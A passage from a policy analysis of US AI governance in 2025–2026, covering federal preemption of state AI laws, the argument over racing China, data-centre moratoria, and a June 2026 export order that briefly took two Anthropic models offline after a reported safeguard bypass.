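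The only state law Trump named was Colorado's, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", or unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued, on grounds unrelated to China, that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Commerce Department's list was due in March but had not appeared when the government intervened, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

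Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notifying people, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Colorado's legislators had already been trying to amend and delay the law.

The federal government also supported xAI in its lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company appealed.

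In July the FTC asked for public comments on a draft statement that federal rules can implicitly override laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted that none of the past year's main federal attempts to freeze state AI laws was a statute.

Bills in Congress have become narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe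 models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so a simple freeze now has little chance of passing.

### The case that deregulation weakens security

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the belief that a country must give up AI oversight to stay safe. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Much of his evidence that companies promote the belief comes from their March 2025 submissions to the US government, which had asked for advice on an AI action plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 and that state rules could undermine national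 security. Google asked the government to override state laws that affect frontier models. Anthropic supported the aim of American dominance and wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models.

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three premises are all true. One is that a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead, but he says rivals catch up within months. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change jobs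 and countries.

These figures show that Chinese companies caught up quickly on that measure, but they cover only released models and end in early 2025. Users' preferences are also a poor guide to whether a model can find software flaws or speed up research, abilities that matter more to security.

Another premise is that rules slow companies down enough to affect the race. Abiri points out that China, the supposedly unregulated rival, has its own pre-launch reviews, and that one of them delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. He also cites evidence that good rules can help business. In Britain, firms that tested financial products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more money. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the system.

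The evidence is mixed. Baidu's delay shows that China regulates AI, but also that a review can hold a company back for half a year in a field where, on Abiri's account, leads last only months. The drug regulator became faster partly because companies began paying fees for reviews, so its record supports well-funded regulators more than regulation in general. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

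The last premise is that arriving first makes a country safer overall, despite the dangers of moving fast. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe. Without labelling and disclosure rules, foreign propagandists can spread fake images and voices cheaply. Over the next few years, models that nobody has to test could help small groups build biological weapons. Later, companies and states might race to deploy systems they cannot control.

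His first answer makes this one harder to defend. If AI abilities spread across borders within months, American rules cannot by themselves keep those abilities from hostile states or terrorists, who could use a foreign model. Domestic rules can still reduce some dangers, for example by requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

### The case for staying ahead

People who fear falling behind can make a stronger argument than the one for the 2025 freeze. A country with better AI might find weaknesses in its rival's networks, read its communications and plan military operations faster. If AI also speeds up AI research, even a lead of a few months could grow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years, and that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries with different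 values. A country that stops alone cannot check whether its rival has stopped too, and may have to depend on the restraint of a government it does not trust.

A lead might also make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one or two years, unlike one of one or two months, would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous moment, for example by spending six extra months making its systems controllable. On this view, slowing down today would take away the chance to be careful later.

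Rivalry with China is a good argument for protecting laboratories from theft and against the US halting AI development alone, but it does not justify a freeze on nearly all state AI laws. A law against fake nude images or biased hiring software has little effect on who trains the most powerful model. The argument can also support more federal control, and the administration that wanted fewer state rules issued an order in June 2026 that took two AI models offline.

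Rivalry has not always led to lower safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recall that American engineers developed modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and elected institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now use the race with China to make that decision themselves. The comparison is limited because the superpowers were racing to build bombs rather than power stations, whereas AI regulation would often slow down the very product the two countries are competing over.

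### Dangers to humanity and contests between nations

Buzan and Wæver's 2009 article on macrosecuritisation helps explain why AI can appear both as a danger to everyone and as a prize for one country. They argued that some security claims are large enough to organise many smaller ones. During the Cold War, governments on each side said they were defending a whole way of life, and many regional disputes were treated as less important than that struggle. Such a claim can unite countries against a common danger, but the Cold War divided most of the world into two hostile camps. A leader who speaks for "the free world" may therefore seem to speak for everyone while describing a contest with a rival.

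In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Sears applied the idea of securitisation to dangers that could threaten the whole human species. His cases run from atomic energy in the 1940s to climate change and AI. Sears found that the view that humanity was at risk and states had to restrain themselves together usually competed with the view that the nation was at risk from a rival and had to become stronger. When the great powers preferred the national view, they failed to deal with the shared danger.

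The clearest example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States still had its own, and an arms race followed. Sears also found partial successes, including agreements on the ozone layer, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, so he does not think failure is inevitable.

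Sears's thesis has two weaknesses. He defines failure partly as a response too weak to reduce the danger, which makes it harder to test whether national framing produces weak responses. Rivalry may also cause both the framing and the failure. If Soviet and American leaders already distrusted each other too much to share control of the bomb, framing it differently might not have helped.

Aschenbrenner's essay is an example of the national account. He wrote that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that "the United States must win", and he expected the government to take over its development in a vast secret programme. He worried most that China or another adversary might steal an American model just as AI began to automate AI research. He dismissed the idea of a pause in a few words.

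In an online forum debate, critics used Sears's thesis against him. They counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". More importantly, they doubted that a government would ever use its lead to slow down. The United States continued to build the atomic bomb after Germany's programme had failed, and in the 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The critics added that a rival that expected superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent might attack before the system was finished.

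Aschenbrenner's defenders replied that a pause and a treaty both looked politically impossible, so people worried about AI should work with the national security officials who had influence. They added that he thought researchers could solve the control problem in months if they had a large enough lead. Much of the dispute depends on that estimate. If the problem takes decades, a two-year lead helps little, and the competitors have a strong reason to stop together. The critics' historical point is persuasive because Aschenbrenner's plan relies on leaders treating the race as a matter of survival until they are ahead and then willingly giving up part of their advantage.

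### The talks between Trump and Xi

The talks of September and November 2026 give some evidence on whether a shared danger can reduce this rivalry. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to the Chinese government's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is close to what Xi had said in Shanghai in July.

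American officials described more than this. Trump told reporters that both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but did not specify them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The agreement Bessent described would restrict both armies, but neither government can hold the other to it without a text. It is also unclear whether "taking part" means approving each strike or supervising a system that selects targets by itself.

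The dialogue and the incident channel are useful even between enemies, because they can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but they do not limit what either country may build. In September China's minister of state security was also warning that American models endangered Chinese infrastructure, so talk of a shared danger had not replaced talk of rivalry. The closest parallel among Sears's partial successes is nuclear non-proliferation, where the superpowers kept their own arsenals but agreed to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Even that agreement was a written treaty with inspections, and the United States and China have nothing comparable for AI.

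## Moratoria on data centres in the United States

While the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI models, hundreds of American towns and counties halted the construction of data centres, the large buildings full of servers where companies train and run those models. These moratoria affect AI only indirectly, because they limit the supply of computing power without restricting how anyone uses it. Most of the local moratoria cite electricity costs, water and noise. A bill in Congress that would halt construction nationwide also cites the future of humanity.

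### How a local moratorium works

American states have broad authority, called the "police power", to protect public health, safety and welfare. They pass part of it to local governments through zoning laws, which determine what people may build and where. A council or county board uses this authority when it pauses a type of development.

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of moratoria on data centres, solar and wind farms and battery storage, describes two legal forms a moratorium can take. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes data centres from the list of permitted uses and must go through the same steps as any other zoning change. A police-power ordinance bans the activity of building them. It involves fewer steps, but a court may strike it down if the judge decides it really regulates land use.

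Officials normally begin by writing findings that explain what is wrong with the existing rules and why a pause is needed. They give notice of a public hearing, in most states 10 to 30 days ahead, then hold the hearing and vote. During the pause, planners study the problem and draft permanent rules. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026), these "study periods" last from 45 days to a year, and the new rules cover matters such as generator noise, the distance between buildings and their neighbours, construction traffic and who pays for grid improvements. The moratorium ends on a fixed date, or sooner if the permanent rules are ready, unless the council extends it.

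Minnesota's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a local government must impose a moratorium in good faith and promptly carry out the study it is meant to allow. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled on two moratoria near Lake Tahoe that had together lasted about 32 months. It held that a temporary moratorium does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but advised "special skepticism" towards any that exceed a year. Some states also limit how long a moratorium can last. Utah allows six months at first, while California allows 45 days and then extensions up to a total of two years.

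Two states, Pennsylvania and Virginia, do not let local governments impose moratoria. Loudoun County in Virginia, the largest data centre market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully pause applications, so it required each new data centre to obtain special approval instead. The number of moratoria in a state is therefore a poor measure of how strongly its residents object to data centres.

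Many local governments draft their moratoria badly. Bommarito examined the texts of 348 moratoria, including some on solar, wind and batteries, and found that 59% did not define what they paused and 77% contained no exemptions. Only about one in five had the detailed findings that courts expect.

### DeKalb County's hundred days

In July 2025 the Board of Commissioners of DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium in a dispute over a proposed data centre campus on about 95 acres in Ellenwood. Its resolution cited diesel generator exhaust, water demand, stormwater, noise and a possible rise in electricity rates. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that a temporary moratorium does not need a formal ordinance. Courts in several other states require one, because a moratorium suspends zoning rules that were made by ordinance.

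DeKalb's hundred-day moratorium was due to end in the autumn, but the board extended it more than once, and by the end of April 2026 it had lasted about nine months. Bommarito counts it among the moratoria most exposed to a legal challenge, because a court may treat repeated renewals without progress on new rules as a disguised ban. The first extension is weak evidence of the board's motives, however, because a hundred days was probably too short to write rules for a new industry. Most places that allow extensions require the council to explain what it has done so far, why the work is unfinished and how much longer it needs.

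### How many there are and what they stop

In March 2026, more than 100 communities had moratoria on data centres and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By early November, the DIGS lab at the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states, according to Hunter (2026) in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher figure, but it includes permanent bans and may include expired moratoria.

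According to the DIGS records, local governments adopted 73 moratoria in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The most common length is one year. Councils have extended at least 25 of the moratoria, and many others are due to expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027.

Voters have supported restrictions even more strongly than councils have. In November 2026 they approved 33 of the 34 local ballot measures that would restrict data centres. Some of these were permanent, including bans in two Kansas communities. All 13 measures supporting data centres failed, with an average of 20.2% of the vote.

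Moratoria have had little effect on construction so far. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and data centre industries, checked the projects one by one in October. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with a moratorium, but the firm expected delays to only about 2.3 gigawatts, across three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most moratoria did not cover the sites or permits of nearby projects, or were not in force at a time when they could delay them. Some places, such as Oshkosh in Wisconsin, had no proposed projects and wanted rules in place before any were proposed. The audit could not count projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition, and it left out a pause on environmental permits in Texas.

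### Governors act before the legislatures

By 8 June 2026, legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoria, and 12 of those proposals had not advanced beyond introduction, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). In April, Maine's legislature became the first to pass one, which applied to data centres above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, saying she supported a temporary pause but wanted an exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay.

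New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres on 4 June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul decided to act on her own (Hughes 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*) and signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July. It required the state's environmental agency to stop processing incomplete permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until another agency had studied their effects. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and it does not affect local permits, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Hochul has spoken of a pause of about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

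The order is milder than the legislature's bill because it covers only larger sites and exempts developers whose applications were already complete. Its procedure is more unusual, since one official set the terms after the legislature had voted for different ones. It still falls well short of emergency rule, because Hochul was directing state agencies in their normal work and the study includes a public hearing and a chance to comment. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that a bill with stringent rules for data centres was still on its way to her in early December.

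On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, halted data centre approvals until regulators had audited every data centre proposed for connection to the state's grid. ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) reported that nobody knew how long the audits would take. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described this as the latest of several escalating steps before the November election.

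Governor Abbott's original order meant possible delays for about 300 large projects in Texas but did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Two campaign groups later identified 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after Abbott announced a moratorium, as Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. The statewide pauses in New York and Texas both rest on governors' orders rather than statutes.

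### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on 25 March, would go much further. Once law, it would immediately ban starting or continuing work to build or upgrade AI data centres. Centres already in operation could keep running. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or server racks that draw a great deal of power, even if nobody uses them for AI.

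The halt would last until Congress passed further laws that met several conditions. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release. Congress would have to adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

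Some of these conditions would be very hard to meet. Regulators can design electricity prices that protect households, but nobody knows how to ensure that no one loses a job to AI. The bill also names nobody to judge whether the new laws are good enough. In practice, Congress could end the halt whenever it wanted by repealing the statute, whether or not it had met the conditions.

The export ban is just as broad. The commerce secretary would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has all of these laws today, so the ban would apply to allies such as Britain and Japan as well as to China. It would also make it harder for American companies to avoid the moratorium by building abroad. The energy secretary would also gain powers, including the right to inspect data centres and issue subpoenas.

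Neither chamber has voted on the bill. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with 14 other Democrats, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, judged the bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

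### Power bills and the future of humanity

The local, state and federal measures all pause construction, but they rest on different reasons and end in different ways.

| | Typical local moratorium | New York order | Texas pause | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Council or county board | Governor | Governor | Congress |
| What stops | Local approvals | State environmental permits for large sites | Grid approvals, then environmental permits | All construction and upgrades |
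| Main concerns | Bills, water, noise | Grid, water, costs, noise | Grid, water, tax breaks | Jobs, bills, control of AI, human survival |
| How it ends | Fixed date, often extended | Completion of a study | Completion of audits | New laws that meet the conditions |

The DIGS lab found that utility rates, water and higher costs made up most of the reasons for moratoria prompted by community concerns. The official reasons may be incomplete, because a council that cited human extinction in a zoning ordinance would have trouble defending the ordinance in court. But a March 2026 Gallup survey, which Hunter cites, found similar concerns among the public. In it, 71% of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, and opponents most often mentioned its use of resources such as water and energy.

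The federal bill's findings, by contrast, mention electricity once and never mention water or noise. They quote company heads and scientists on lost jobs, surveillance and extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity. They also quote the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", although her examples were surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Sanders was more literal, saying leading scientists had told him that AI beyond human control would threaten the survival of the human race.

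Most local moratoria are strict measures produced by ordinary politics. They rely on zoning law, and councils normally adopt them after a public hearing. Residents often raise the alarm and officials are the audience, whereas Wæver was mostly concerned with elites who declare a threat in order to gain control. In May 2026, more than 350 residents attended a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300-megawatt data centre, and the board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium. These measures give extra authority to councils and planning departments. Security agencies gain nothing from them, although Bigo's account of securitisation might lead one to expect that they would.

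Some moratoria come closer to emergency measures. A Californian council can adopt an urgency ordinance if it finds a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The law requires this finding, but the threat need not be to anyone's survival. Several cities and counties, including Oakley and Imperial County, began with 45-day urgency ordinances and then extended them by months or years. State law requires a written progress report before the ordinance expires. Still, a council that keeps renewing an urgent measure without doing the study is no longer doing ordinary planning, even if its only concern is noise.

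The federal bill is a securitising move because it presents AI as a danger to humanity and demands an immediate halt. It has not yet persuaded Congress, its enabling audience. If it passed after the usual hearings and votes, it would be an extremely strict law but not an exceptional measure. It would also address the danger of losing control of AI only indirectly. A halt would slow the growth of computing power, but laboratories could keep training more capable models in their existing data centres.

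### Jobs, taxes, electricity and China

Opponents of moratoria argue that data centres bring work and money. President Trump wrote in August 2026 that communities that resisted data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". The developers of a 200-megawatt project on the site of a former Remington Arms factory in Ilion, New York, promise more than 274 permanent jobs and over 1,000 in construction. Those figures include jobs from the housing and businesses also planned there. This is a small number of permanent jobs for a project that uses so much electricity, but a village that has lost a factory may still want them.

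A large data centre can also pay local taxes that fund schools and roads. Hochul partly accepts this argument, since her order told a state agency to advise communities on how to negotiate with developers for money for public services. But tax breaks can cancel out much of the revenue. Hochul wants to repeal New York's sales tax exemptions for massive data centres, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers to give financial guarantees in return for tax incentives.

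Supporters of moratoria make their strongest case on electricity. American data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to government estimates cited in Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*. Residents fear that they will pay for the new power lines and power stations. According to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62* (2026), data centres in New York had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the grid by May 2026, and other customers could be left paying for unneeded equipment if some of these data centres are never built. Noor cites a Bloomberg analysis that found power costs had risen by 267% over five years in some areas with many data centres, but the figure alone does not show how much of the rise the data centres caused.

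Critics of moratoria reply that governments can make data centres cover their own costs without stopping construction. Some states are considering "bring your own power" rules (Stateside, *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*, 2026). Anchorage, Alaska, limits data centres to commercial and industrial zones and makes developers show that the utilities can handle the demand (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Supporters answer that allowing unchecked expansion is also a choice, and that communities are entitled to decide before the boom overwhelms them. A permit system like Anchorage's is better than a ban once it exists, and the best argument for a moratorium is that it gives a small planning office time to set one up.

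The Trump administration has also said that building faster is essential to staying ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald. This is a weak argument against local moratoria, because a developer who meets one can often build in another county, and SemiAnalysis expects delays to only about a ninth of the capacity planned in the affected areas. The argument is much stronger against the federal bill, which would leave developers nowhere in the country to build. The bill's sponsors answer that their export ban would stop the global race. The ban would slow countries that depend on American hardware, but it could not stop China from building data centres with its own chips. The sponsors also cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have said they would support slowing down if other countries did the same, but the bill would halt American construction without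 waiting for other countries.

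## The June 2026 US order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most advanced AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everybody. By contrast, a town that wants to pause a data centre normally has to give notice and hold a hearing.

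### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had launched the two models on 9 June. Fable 5, the public model, was a limited version of Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use because of fears about its hacking abilities, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Another American company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

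Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic disabled both models that evening and left its older ones running.

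After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, including foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable stayed offline. The more powerful model came back first, which would make sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the models, because they could vet a short list of organisations but not everyone who signed up for Fable.

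On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending an order that had lasted eighteen days, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for these models and future ones. The order thus gave the government a say over models that did not yet exist. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. He wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

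### The law behind the letter

The United States uses export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from hostile states. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on civilian products that also have military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence to send an item to a particular country. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

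Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a certain type of transaction. The requirement applies at once, and the bureau does not have to publish a rule or invite comments. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

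The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence end uses (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), which covers products that might go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick mentioned the risk of military-intelligence users obtaining the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald. But his order covered all foreigners worldwide, including Canadians and Britons, and he did not explain what a military intelligence service could do with the models.

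He also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This provision suits an AI model better, but under the same section, several agencies are supposed to identify such technologies together. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department to state its full legal basis and whether it had followed the required interagency steps.

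The order covered foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, the law treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to an Indian engineer in a California office counts as exporting them to India. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

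### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable runs on Anthropic's servers, which take users' requests and send back answers over the internet, so users never receive the model itself. Whether Lutnick had the power to stop this depends on whether sending an answer counts as exporting the technology.

| Who | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic's American offices who handles the weights | The model itself | Probably, as a deemed export |
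| A foreign customer in the United States | Answers | Doubtful, because Anthropic releases neither weights nor source code |
| A customer abroad | Answers | Doubtful, unless an answer is itself controlled technology |

The Harvard Law Review essay makes a strong case that ordinary use is not an export. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to a technology does not necessarily count as a release. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Its definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

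That last point matters because the government's best reply is that using a model can let someone copy its abilities, so access amounts to a transfer. In a method called distillation, a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic itself has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the bureau does not treat that possibility as a release.

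Rozenshtein suggests another basis for the order. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. A model's answer that helped somebody build such software might therefore itself be an export. This could justify controls on particular answers, but Lutnick required a licence for the whole models. To justify that, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

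Congress also seems to have thought there was a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove that the government lacked the power. On balance, the order's legal basis was sound for the few foreign employees who handled the weights but weak for the millions of people who only typed questions.

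On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order. Legion is American, but it depends on Anthropic's models and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". One of its claims was that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

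Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge answered that question, so the government can use the same legal theory again. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and a long legal fight over its best products would have been expensive even if it won.

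### "Recklessness" or a misunderstanding

The administration blamed Anthropic. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the president's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused and put sales before safety, and the export order was a last resort.

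Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no model provider could make its safeguards perfect, and that a general standard of recalling products over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases.

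Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, and the government did not publish its evidence. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon would lose money if Anthropic's sales fell, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attempt to hurt a competitor, although it also develops its own models. The R Street Institute, which opposed the order, reported that a cybersecurity researcher who had seen the findings said they involved only questions that people defending a system would normally ask. A separate report, based on a single source, suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

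Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two standards for restricting a model. The incremental standard restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere, while the broader standard restricts any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental standard. Hoefer thinks the broader one deserves more respect than its critics give it, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But it would cover almost every advanced model, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict others with similar hacking abilities, so if officials were applying the broader standard, they were applying it to only one company.

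Anthropic's complaint about procedure is stronger than its complaint about the facts because it does not depend on how serious the bypass was. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Italy's data protection authority also suspended ChatGPT without a hearing in 2023, but it published its objections and soon listed the conditions for lifting the ban. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but not which flaw Anthropic had to fix.

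Customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, says the order did not target Europe, whether it was a justified or an excessive response to a security problem. That seems right, since it affected Anthropic's American customers too. But Europeans can still worry about depending on a service that one American official can stop.

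### The regular channels in June 2026

The government already had ways to examine new models, but none allowed it to stop a release.

| Channel | Basis | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Agreements with the companies | Examine a model before release |
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary participation | Examine a model for up to 30 days before release |
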